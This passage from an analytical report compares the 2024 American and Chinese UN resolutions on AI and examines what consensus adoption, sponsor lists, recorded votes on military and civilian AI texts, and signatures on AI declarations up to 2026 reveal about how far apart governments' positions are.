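The two texts overlap from the first operative paragraph, in which the Assembly "resolves to bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides". The Chinese text also reaffirms the American one and repeats most of its definition of safe AI. In both, systems should be human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, and should fully respect human rights. The American definition also includes "privacy preserving", but the word "privacy" does not appear anywhere in the Chinese text.

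That omission is weak evidence of disagreement, because China had already sponsored the American text, including its privacy clauses, and its own resolution was about something narrower. The American list of safety measures is much more detailed, but that doesn't show that China wanted weaker safety rules. Even the American list only encourages states to act "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities.

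The human rights clauses differ more in substance. In the American text, the Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. China also sponsored this text. However, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* points out that China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Governments that sponsor the same human rights clause can still disagree about which AI systems violate those rights.

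Razdan and other reporters also presented a phrase on market access, "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", as a central demand of China's July text. The American text had contained the same words three months earlier, though they may have been a concession to China. China's version is somewhat stronger, since it has the Assembly call on the international community to provide such an environment, while the American version recognises a need for more collaboration on it.

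On 21 June, ten days before the Chinese text passed, the US Treasury proposed a rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. After the adoption, Fu told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment (Lederer 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). The United States had just sponsored the clause along with China, so it evidently did not think the clause ruled out its own investment limits.

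The Chinese text also expresses concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development. The American text has no direct counterpart to this clause. China could cite the clause against American sanctions, but the United States could still sponsor the resolution because the clause does not identify any particular action as unlawful.

Fu said that China had also wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The Chinese text is more modest, with the Assembly supporting a central role for the UN in "international development cooperation" rather than in the regulation of AI. Either China settled for less to gain sponsors, or it never asked for more and Fu was describing its general position rather than the resolution.

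Both texts exclude military AI. Neither covers the decisions that an agency with inspectors would have to make, such as how large a training run may be or who may enter a data centre. The American text contains no rules, no governance body and no process for drafting a treaty. States can therefore agree on both resolutions and still be far apart on all of these matters.

### What a consensus can prove

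A consensus on a resolution is weak evidence that states hold similar positions. On a scale from 0 to 100, with no resolution at 0 and a proposed text at 10, the acceptance rule from the theory of vetoes implies that every state with an ideal point above 5 accepts the text, because its ideal point is closer to 10 than to 0. A state at 6 and a state at 90 both join the consensus, although they are 84 points apart.

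Acceptance puts a floor under each state's ideal point but no ceiling over it. It therefore puts no upper limit on the distance between two states, apart from the one that the ends of the scale impose. If the text is at t and the status quo is at 0, the floor is t/2, and two states that both accept can be almost 100 − t/2 apart:

| Text | Ideal points that accept it | Two accepting states can be up to |
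|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 5 | 95 apart |
| 40 | above 20 | 80 apart |
| 80 | above 40 | 60 apart |

A demanding text is more informative than a mild one, but two states that both accept a text at 80 can still be 60 points apart.

A second consensus still sets no upper limit on a state's position. If the first text moved policy from 0 to 10 and a later one moves it from 10 to 20, joining the later text raises the lower limit from 5 to 15. The two 2024 resolutions also had largely different subjects, so they were not successive steps on one scale.

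Refusals let us put an upper limit on the distance between two states. If a state accepts the text at 10 and then refuses a move from 10 to 40, its ideal point lies between 5 and 25. If two states both do this, they can't be more than 20 points apart. When states adopt a text by consensus, they make their refusals during the negotiations, by rejecting wording. Successive drafts with each delegation's objections would therefore be much better evidence of preference distance than the final text, which omits the rejected wording.

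All of this assumes that the text is binding and that states have no diplomatic reasons to join it. A simple way to relax both assumptions is to say that a state joins if

w × (|x − q| − |x − t|) + r > 0

where x is its ideal point, q the status quo and t the text. The weight w is 1 for a text that states will carry out in full and 0 for one that they will ignore. The last term, r, is the diplomatic gain from joining, such as goodwill or a favour returned.

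If a state is at 2, q is at 0, t is at 10 and r is 1, the text would move policy from 2 points away from the state to 8 points away, a loss of 6. If the text is binding, the sum is −6 + 1 = −5, and the state refuses. If w is only 0.1, the sum is −0.6 + 1 = 0.4, and the state joins even though it would prefer no resolution. A non-binding text may therefore fail to establish even the floor.

That calculation applies to states that choose to join. The 70 members that did not sponsor the American text, including Russia, Iran and Mexico, only let it pass.

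### Scaling sponsorship

Sponsorship is more informative than silence, because a government has to ask to be listed as a sponsor. In *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data*, the political scientists Mesquita, Martins and Seabra used sponsor lists to place states on a scale. They recorded when each state joined each of the 2,518 Assembly drafts from 2009 to 2019, counting revisions of the same text as one draft. An original author scored 3, a state that joined later but before the last opportunity scored 2, a state that joined at the last opportunity scored 1, and a non-sponsor scored 0.

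They then fitted a model from the same family as the one Bailey and colleagues use for votes, but did not hold repeated resolutions fixed. A change in the agenda can therefore look like a change in a state's position.

The results broadly resemble the vote-based ideal points. One dimension fits the data adequately, with a large group of mostly developing countries on one side and a smaller Western group on the other. The two scales differ sharply at the extremes, though. The United States and Israel are at one end of the voting scale and Syria, Iran and Cuba at the other, while the sponsorship scale runs from European states to members of the G77, the UN's main coalition of developing countries, with African states such as Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau furthest out.

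The United States moves to the middle of the scale, mostly because it sponsors few drafts. It sponsored 575 over the period and Israel 465, while the average member sponsored about 875 and even Liechtenstein sponsored 588. States that sponsor few drafts score near zero whatever their views, and more active states score closer to one end or the other. A score near zero can therefore belong to a moderate government or to one that rarely takes part. Any gap between the United States and China on this scale would partly reflect how active their delegations are.

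Mesquita, Martins and Seabra treat this as a strength and read the scale as a measure of multilateralism, meaning a state's willingness to work through bodies with wide membership. In support, they report that their scores correlate at 0.56 with an index of political globalisation, which counts such things as embassies, treaties and peacekeeping missions. The correlation for vote-based ideal points is 0.27.

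However, the footnote with these figures is confusing. It gives two correlations for the sponsorship scores, 0.56 and −0.34, and describes both as the correlation for absolute values, meaning distance from the middle of the scale. If the correlation for absolute values is −0.34, states further from the middle are less globalised on average, which would count against the multilateralism reading. The 0.56 might then show only that European states, which have high positive scores, also score high on the index.

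A more basic difficulty, which Mesquita and his co-authors concede, is that one can predict a state's position fairly safely from the groups it belongs to. Austria's score rose when it led the EU group because the leader's name goes first on many joint drafts, though Austria's views had presumably not changed. Scores also change slowly, so the method would be poor at detecting a sudden shift such as the American one of 2025.

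The American ambassador lobbied for months to get China onto the 2024 list of sponsors, so this case does not fit an argument made by researchers on the US Congress. They argue that sponsor lists should be closer to sincere preferences than votes are, because members sponsor bills before party leaders put pressure on them.

### What the two sponsor lists add

The American text had 123 sponsors and the Chinese one more than 140, in an Assembly of 193, so at least 70 states must have sponsored both. If each list had been drawn at random from the membership, about 90 states would have been on both. An overlap of about 90 would therefore not be evidence of agreement between the two camps. Chance-corrected similarity scores are meant to account for the overlap expected by chance.

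The early sponsors are more revealing. All 27 members of the European Union sponsored the American text, 19 of them from the start, but none was among the first 28 sponsors of the Chinese text. Those 28 are all in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Caribbean. Of the 27 besides China, 12 also sponsored the American text, whereas 27 states drawn at random would have included about 17 of its sponsors. The 15 that did not sponsor it include Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela.

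The early lists reflect a division close to the one between Europe and the G77 that Mesquita et al. found across the Assembly's work. This division is hardly specific to AI. Governments on poor terms with Washington were early supporters of a Chinese text but not of an American one, and they might have done the same on almost any subject.

The division is also incomplete, because Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on the first list of sponsors for both texts. Zambia later co-hosted a meeting on AI capacity building with China, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. Sponsoring both texts is an easy choice for a government that wants help with AI, and it does not mean that the government is halfway between the two powers on any question about regulation.

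A simple count treats the United States and China as sponsors of both texts. On the weighted scheme, the United States scores 3 on its own text and China, which joined at the last minute, scores 1. On the Chinese text, China scores 3 and the United States scores 1, or possibly 2, depending on when it joined. The weights distinguish leading a resolution from joining one, but do not reflect why a state joined.

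### Common ground, courtesy or competition

The two texts arguably reflect real common ground. China chose to sponsor the American text, although 70 other members did not, and so put its name to a human rights clause that critics can now quote against it. The United States supported the Chinese text, which credits the UN with an important role in spreading AI skills. Fu called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role". Lederer took the pair as a sign that the two governments were cooperating on the first international steps on AI.

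But the same behaviour would make sense if the two countries agreed on very little. If the United States had refused to sponsor help for poor countries, it would have lost goodwill with many of the 140 states that did sponsor it, while joining them had almost no downside. China faced a similar choice in March. The United States may also have sponsored China's resolution in return for China's sponsorship of its own. In the formula above, r was probably large compared with anything the texts would change.

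The United States and China competed to some extent for credit. President Biden's executive order on AI had directed the government to "lead efforts" towards an international framework, and the American resolution followed from that. Xinhua presented the Chinese resolution as embodying the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had launched in October 2023. It also reported "over 140 countries saying yes", which makes a count of sponsors sound like the result of a vote.

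Governments can compete for leadership in this way whether they agree on content or deeply disagree. Two governments with the same ideal point may both want to be the one that wrote the text. Rivalry over who leads therefore doesn't measure preference distance, and neither does the consensus. Calling the resolutions rivals fairly describes the diplomacy around them but is misleading about their content.

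The best evidence of whether the two governments agreed comes from the few points where their shared wording can be compared with actual policy. They interpreted the same words about investment in opposite ways within days, but had no comparable clash over capacity building, where both were prepared to support voluntary help. Modest agreement on capacity building is therefore the most plausible common ground in the two texts, at least for 2024.

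The American position changed after 2024. The American resolution tied AI closely to the 2030 Agenda, the development goals that UN members adopted in 2015. In 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would "no longer reaffirm the 2030 Agenda as a matter of course", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments*. At the same meeting, the Assembly adopted a resolution from Tajikistan on AI and development in Central Asia. The United States dissociated itself from the paragraph on the Agenda and opposed the plan for an AI centre in Tajikistan's capital, Dushanbe. It later went further and voted against UN texts on AI. The 2024 sponsorship is evidence of the Biden administration's position, and a researcher who used it to place the United States today would be ignoring much of what Washington has since put on record.

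## Recorded votes on artificial intelligence since 2023

The General Assembly and its committees have held at least nine recorded votes on AI since 2023, counting each text once per session. Seven concern military uses, which the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 excluded. The totals list yes votes, no votes and abstentions, in that order.

| Vote | Total | United States | China | Russia |
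|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | yes | abstained | no |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | yes | not opposed | no |
| Military AI, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | yes | not opposed | no |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | no | abstained | no |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | no | yes or absent | no |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | no | not opposed | no |
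| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | no | yes | yes or absent |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee) | 163–5–9 | no | not opposed | no |
| Russian draft on AI governance, November 2026 (committee) | 79–57–47 | no | not reported | yes |

UN meeting summaries usually list the states that voted against a text when there are few of them, but often omit those that abstained. "Not opposed" means that a state is not listed as voting against the text, so it may have voted yes, abstained or missed the vote.

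Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a further human decision. In its 2025 resolution on them, the Assembly asked the parties to an existing weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". The 2025 resolution on military AI, a broader subject, set up informal talks in Geneva. The resolution on nuclear command was new that year. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the voting results for all three.

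States usually vote on such texts twice, first in committee and then in the plenary, so comparing the two results gives a rough check on reliability. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, gives the 2025 committee result on that subject as 156–5–8. The plenary result was 164–6–7. Eight more states took part in the second vote, and the balance hardly changed. The results are therefore consistent, but the second vote adds little new evidence, so a researcher should not count the pair as two observations.

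### The American reversal

The United States voted for all three texts in 2023 and 2024. In December 2025, under the Trump administration, it voted against all three put to a vote, two of which continued work it had supported a year earlier.

The military AI text changed little. The 2024 resolution had led to a report by the Secretary-General, with contributions from governments. The 2025 one asked for a meeting to discuss the report. The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 and was the first of its kind under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

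The American delegation said the resolution risked becoming a first step towards a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links this objection to Trump's call for the United States to win a race for global dominance in AI.

A three-day exchange of views is far from central control, so the United States was evidently voting on where it thought the talks would lead. This complicates any spatial reading of the vote. In the standard model, a state compares the text with the status quo and supports whichever is closer to its ideal point. A state that votes on what it expects to happen five years later may reject a text that is itself quite close to its ideal point.

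Russia opposed the same texts, but apparently for other reasons. It told the First Committee in 2025 that it attached great importance to military AI and wanted a substantive discussion of it in the relevant international forums, so it was not against international talks on the subject as such.

### From consensus to opposition on the scientific panel

The change in the American position on the UN's civilian work on AI was odder, because the same administration was in office throughout. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in which 40 experts assess AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments discuss how to respond to them.

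The United States chose not to ask for a vote on the AI text. At the same meeting, it asked for one on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only no vote, against 114 yes votes and 19 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes both decisions. A government can stay silent on a text it dislikes, so this choice does not show that the United States supported the AI text.

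Six months later the Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members, and this time the United States asked for a vote. Its representative objected strongly to the panel "as currently constituted" and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

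The words "as currently constituted" could mean that Washington objected to some of the people chosen for the panel. But its complaint about the UN's mandate applied just as much in August, before anyone had been chosen. Either the administration's view hardened over the next six months, or it already had objections in August and allowed the panel to be approved without pressing them.

How a data set records the American position on the panel depends on how it treats consensus decisions. If it counts them as yes votes, the United States moves from one end of the voting scale to the other within six months. If it leaves them out, it records only a no vote.

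China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". China neither opposed the panel nor abstained, so it almost certainly voted yes. Turnout was low, with 72 of the 193 members not recorded as voting, compared with 16 for the December texts on military AI and autonomous weapons. The panel's 117 yes votes are therefore weaker evidence of how much support it had than the same number would have been in December.

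### The Russian draft

Eight of the nine votes were lopsided. The exception was the vote on a draft that Russia put to the Second Committee in November 2026. In the draft, the Assembly would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and address support for the panel and the dialogue. The draft also includes a clause on protecting human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian daily Kommersant, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors.

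Little of this goes beyond what the Assembly had adopted by consensus in August 2025, so the 57 votes against need explaining. According to EconoTimes, Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said it objected mainly on procedural grounds. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks there had begun. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

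Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate anything. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that the committee had approved the text despite Western opposition (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). Some states may have voted against the draft because Russia wrote it, since the war in Ukraine has left few Western governments willing to support a Russian initiative.

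In February the EU welcomed the panel in a statement that also covered Australia, Canada, Norway and Switzerland. All four voted against the Russian draft in November. They do not object to the UN working on AI, so their November votes were against the text or how Russia brought it forward. The United States voted against both the panel and the draft.

EconoTimes, relying on the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Коммерсантъ reports 42. The UN's figure is safer to use, and the draft passes with either. Neither report gives China's vote, and China's absence from the co-sponsors does not show how it voted. The draft goes to the plenary in December.

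### Similarity scores from a handful of votes

The similarity score S runs from −1, for two states that always take opposite sides, to 1, for two that always vote alike. Some of China's votes are unknown, but one can still calculate the range in which its score with the United States must lie, assuming that China took part in every vote and that Russia voted for the panel's members.

| Session | Votes | United States–China | United States–Russia |
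|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2024–25 | 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 |
| 2025–26 | 4 | −0.75 or −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2026–27, committee votes so far | 2 | −1 to 0.5 | 0 |

For 2025–26, the distance between the American and Chinese votes was 1 on autonomous weapons, where China abstained, and 2 each on military AI and the panel. On nuclear command it was 1 if China abstained and 2 if it voted yes. The total is 6 or 7 out of a possible 8, so S is −0.5 or −0.75. Both values are lower than any possible for the year before, so the two governments' votes on AI moved apart whichever way China cast the votes in doubt.

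The size of the drop means much less, because with only four votes in a session, changing one American vote from no to yes can raise S by 0.5. The Assembly also voted on different questions in each session. If it had not voted on the panel's members, the 2025–26 score would have been −0.33 or −0.67.

The last column shows the risk of reading such scores as distances between policies. Two governments can reject the same proposal for opposite reasons, and S counts that as agreement. In 2025–26 the United States looks much closer to Russia than to China, after being as far from Russia as the scale allows. The United States and Russia both voted against three military texts, but Russia would soon introduce its own draft on the UN's role in AI, which the United States would oppose.

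Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa doesn't help here. The United States voted no on all four resolutions in 2025–26, so shuffling its votes among them changes nothing. The disagreement with China expected by chance therefore equals the observed disagreement, and kappa is 0. It would be 0 for any set of Chinese votes except four noes, which would make it undefined (zero divided by zero). Pooling several sessions would add some variety to the American record, but most of it would come from the change of president.

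A cruder calculation is more relevant to an agency with vetoes. If the United States and China could each have blocked these texts by voting no, all three texts up to 2024 would have passed, because neither country opposed them. All six since then, including the one for a three-day meeting, would have failed because the United States voted against them. Governments vote more freely on non-binding texts, and an American delegation with a veto might have negotiated over the wording instead. Still, the calculation does not require a scale, and its result does not depend on China's unknown votes.

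### Why these votes cannot fix a distance

An ideal point model could in principle turn the nine votes into positions. But, as with the American voting record in general, the model fits a run of noes in lopsided votes better the further out it places the state, so the best estimate of its position from the votes alone is infinitely far out.

A finite estimate therefore has to come from the prior, which is what the researcher assumes about the state's position before looking at the new votes. The usual prior is that a state is probably close to where it was the session before, but this doesn't specify how close, and there are too few votes on AI to estimate that.

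Suppose that the United States votes no on four resolutions whose dividing line lies at 1, and that the votes establish only that it is now somewhere above 1. A year earlier it was at −1, when it was voting yes, and China is at −1 now. The prior is a bell curve centred on the old American position, and its standard deviation says how far a state typically moves in a year. Cutting off everything below 1 and averaging what remains gives these estimates:

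| Standard deviation of yearly moves | Estimated American position | Estimated gap from China |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The estimated gap more than doubles from the first row to the last, although every row uses the same votes. Ten more no votes on similar resolutions would not change any of the figures. A published estimate of 3.1 would mostly reflect the choice of 2 in the first column.

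China's position is also uncertain. A yes vote on a text that nearly every state supports is consistent with any position far enough on the yes side. China's two known abstentions on autonomous weapons are more useful, because in the model a state that abstains lies between the two cutpoints, which limit its position on both sides.

Some states abstained in votes on AI for reasons that don't place them halfway between yes and no, so scoring abstentions that way can misstate their positions. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained in the vote on its members because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because developing countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second global dialogue. Zambia may well want the UN to do more on AI than some of the states that voted yes.

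Votes like these can put states in order. Mexico praised the balance of the panel's membership in February and voted for the Russian draft in November. Norway joined the statement welcoming the panel but opposed the draft. The United States opposed both. On a scale of support for the UN's role in AI, that would put Mexico first, then Norway, then the United States, but it would not show whether Norway is closer to Mexico or to the United States. Even the order is uncertain, because the Russian draft may not have divided states by their view of the UN's role. Mexico called for respect for the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue, which is close to what some opponents of the draft were saying.

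More balanced votes would help only if they divided states in the right place. The Russian draft split the membership more evenly than any other text, but it put the United States on the same side as 56 other states. None of the nine votes separated the United States from the United Kingdom and Canada while leaving a few dozen states on each side, though such a vote would be far more informative about the American position.

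### The nuclear vote and the Biden–Xi statement

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. About a year later the Assembly demanded that humans also oversee and keep control of the command and communication systems for nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The United States, but not China, was among the nine states that voted against it.

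The two governments' leaders had publicly agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons a year before the vote, but a researcher who had only the vote would conclude that the governments disagreed about this.

The change of president cannot fully explain why the United States voted no in 2025. Trump's agreement with Xi in November 2026 on human involvement in major military decisions would naturally cover a nuclear launch, so his administration accepts at least a general version of the principle.

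The two texts also differ in scope. The Lima statement concerned only whether to use the weapons, while the Assembly's demand covered the systems around that decision, including the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders back to the forces. A government that insists only a president may order a launch, but wants software to sort through radar data without a person checking each step, would sign the Lima statement and might well oppose the Assembly's demand.

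Some nuclear-armed states would also not welcome the rest of the nuclear text's wording. Its demand was to apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal these states do not want to reach soon. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain and France did not oppose the broader military AI text or abstain on it, so they probably objected to something in the nuclear one.

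The United States opposed both the nuclear text and the broader one, so its objection to the nuclear text is harder to separate from its view of AI governance generally. The Arms Control Association attributes both votes to the same hostility to international controls on AI. That is consistent with the American explanation of the first vote, but the British and French votes against the nuclear text show that a government could reject it without sharing that hostility.

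The gap between the United States and China could look small or large depending on an agency's mandate. If the mandate covered only the decision to launch, the two countries would start from a principle both had already accepted. If it covered every AI system that feeds into that decision, the American vote suggests the United States would refuse, and neither the statement nor the vote shows what China would accept once inspectors were involved.

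### Votes on AI or votes on the UN

The United States now opposes a great many UN texts that have nothing to do with AI. On 29 October 2026, the day of the latest committee vote on autonomous weapons, it was the only state to oppose four other texts about conventional weapons. 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), an article from a Japanese news site, sets out the results:

| Text, October 2026 | Yes–no–abstain | Opponents |
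|---|---|---|
| Illicit trade in small arms | 178–1–0 | United States |
| Improvised explosive devices | 176–1–2 | United States |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 151–1–25 | United States |
| Cluster munitions | 138–1–38 | United States |
| Anti-personnel mines | 158–2–20 | United States, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel, Belarus |

The committee approved eight draft resolutions on conventional weapons that day. The United States voted against the one on autonomous weapons and five of the other seven. At that base rate, a US government with no particular view on AI in weapons would still have voted no on the autonomous weapons text with a probability of about 5/7, or 71%. A government firmly against any rules on the subject would have voted no with a probability of at most 100%, which is 1.4 times as high. The vote is therefore very weak evidence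 that the United States opposes such rules. Seven texts are a small sample, but a somewhat different base rate would give much the same answer.

The United States' stated reasons for opposing other texts can have little to do with their subject. In November 2026 it refused to support a draft on sand and dust storms, which 179 states voted for, because the text mentioned meetings held in Tehran. It opposed a draft on trade and development, arguing in part that the discussion belonged in other forums such as the World Trade Organization. It made much the same argument against the AI panel, which it said exceeded the UN's mandate.

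But the argument that the UN is exceeding its mandate does not explain every US vote against AI resolutions. In February 2026 the United States urged the UN to return to its "core missions", the first of which was international peace and security. Military AI is part of that mission, yet the United States had opposed talks on it two months earlier. It said then that it feared centralised control over a critical technology, which is an objection to governing AI internationally rather than to the UN exceeding its mandate.

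The timing also suggests that US opposition to the AI texts in 2025 was partly about AI. In December 2025, the United States opposed all three military AI texts but let the small arms text pass by consensus, as it had every year since 2022. Russia was the only state to oppose the 2025 text on anti-personnel mines, and the United States joined it a year later. If Washington had been acting only on a general dislike of UN texts, it would probably have turned against the small arms and mines texts at the same time as the AI ones.

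Many of the resolutions on which the United States changed its vote in 2025 had nothing to do with AI, which limits this evidence. The United States was already opposing other security resolutions unrelated to AI. In December 2025, it and Israel were the only states to vote against a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, which 177 states supported. The AI votes of 2025 were part of a wider shift, but that shift was more selective than the one in 2026, so the 2025 votes are better evidence of the US government's views on AI.

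Other states' votes help separate the two explanations. Israel opposed all three military texts of December 2025 but joined the statement welcoming the scientific panel, so it seems to object to limits on weapons rather than to UN work on AI. Paraguay opposed the panel but none of the military texts. The United States was the only member to oppose all four texts in the 2025–26 session. It may have opposed three because it dislikes limits on its own forces and the fourth because it dislikes the UN's civilian role, or it may have opposed all four because it objects to international control of AI.

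The comparison with other subjects is more encouraging for China. In December 2025 it was one of only five states to vote against a resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, which 147 states supported, so it is evidently willing to vote no in a small minority when it dislikes a text. It didn't vote against any of the four AI texts that session, which is modest evidence that it could accept them, at least as recommendations it was free to ignore.

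## Signatures on AI declarations and treaties

Governments have also signed, or declined to sign, a series of AI declarations outside the UN, and each decision is some evidence of what they want. Signing, like sponsoring a UN resolution, requires a government to put its name to the text. But a summit's host country chooses the guests and has a large say in the wording.

The record of signatures covers two series of summits and two treaties. The general AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, with a meeting on the safety of the most capable AI models, and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña in Spain. The treaties are the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body China proposed.

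| Text | Date | United States | China | States that signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military AI | February 2023 | yes | yes | about 60 |
| Bletchley | November 2023 | yes | yes | 28 |
| Seoul, ministers' statement | May 2024 | yes | no | 27 |
| Seoul, military AI | September 2024 | yes | no | 61 |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | yes | could not sign | 9 on the first day |
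| Paris | February 2025 | no | yes | 58 |
| A Coruña, military AI | February 2026 | no | no | 35, later 45 |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | yes | yes | 86 |
| WAICO agreement | July 2026 | no | yes | 29, later 38 |

The UK government (2023) listed the United States and China among the countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The list of ministers in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) includes the United States but not China. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that China signed the Paris statement and that the United States and Britain did not. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the United States and China endorsed the declaration. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives both countries'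 records at all three military AI summits.

Even simple records of which states signed contain errors. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report from A Coruña, omits China from the states that endorsed the 2023 text on military AI. Courthouse News, reporting from The Hague at the time, included China.

The two governments made the same choice on both declarations in 2023, neither of the two in 2024, not on the only one in 2025, and both in 2026. When treaties are included, they made the same choice on none of the three documents in 2024 and two of the three in 2026.

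The United States signed five of the seven declarations and China signed four, so neither always refuses to sign. They made the same choice on four of the seven, or 57%. If each had signed the same number of declarations at random, their choices would have matched 53% of the time on average. The number of matches alone is therefore almost no evidence of how close the two states are.

### Who could sign, and what it cost

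A missing signature counts as a refusal only if the state had a chance to sign. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024 to its members, the European Union and the outside states that had helped draft it. The United States, which had helped, signed that day. China had not helped draft the treaty and could join only by invitation after it came into force, so its absence is not evidence of its views. Similarly, DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported that the hosts of the 2024 summit on military AI chose not to invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

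China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement is harder to interpret. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Brazil, China and Ireland signed in Seoul. Ireland belongs to the European Union, which signed, so its absence probably means nothing. China may have objected to the Seoul text, which went further than the Bletchley one. Its signatories promised to agree on thresholds at which an AI model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*.

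Signing a declaration also commits a government to little. None of the seven declarations is binding, and the New Delhi one has no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes. Suppose a government that favours international limits signs a mild text 95% of the time, and a government that opposes them signs it 80% of the time. A signature is then only about 1.2 times as likely from the first government as from the second, but a refusal is four times as likely from the second as from the first. A refusal is therefore much better evidence of a government's position, provided the government refused because of the text's content.

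The military summits come closest to testing states with increasingly strict texts. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* describes the 2023 text as a "modest" call to action and the 2024 text as more action-oriented. The 2026 text had 20 principles, including risk assessments and clear chains of command. Yasmin Afina, an adviser to the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. China accepted the first text and refused the second, which would give both a lower and an upper bound on its ideal point.

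RSIS treats endorsement as a measure of support for limits on military AI, so the fall from about 60 signatories to 35 would be a serious loss of support. But several people at the summit told Waldersee that some countries hesitated because they didn't know how US-European relations would develop. Horowitz and Kahn likewise argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their standing with the great powers find it hard to sign principles those powers might oppose.

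The later list of 45 endorsers in the *A Coruña Declaration*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives this explanation some support. It includes 22 of the 27 EU members. The other five (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia) all border Russia or Ukraine and depend heavily on American protection. But Finland and Romania are in much the same position, and both signed.

### Reasons for refusing

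China's foreign ministry did not explain why China declined the 2024 military text. When a reporter asked about the summit, the ministry's spokesperson listed China's principles for AI governance and said that other parties had recognised them (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Global Times, a state-run paper, accused foreign media of hyping the refusal but also gave no reason for it (*Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit*, 2024).

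China objected mainly to wording on human involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Yet two months later, in the Lima statement with Joe Biden, Xi Jinping accepted a principle that China had apparently refused in a text with 61 supporters.

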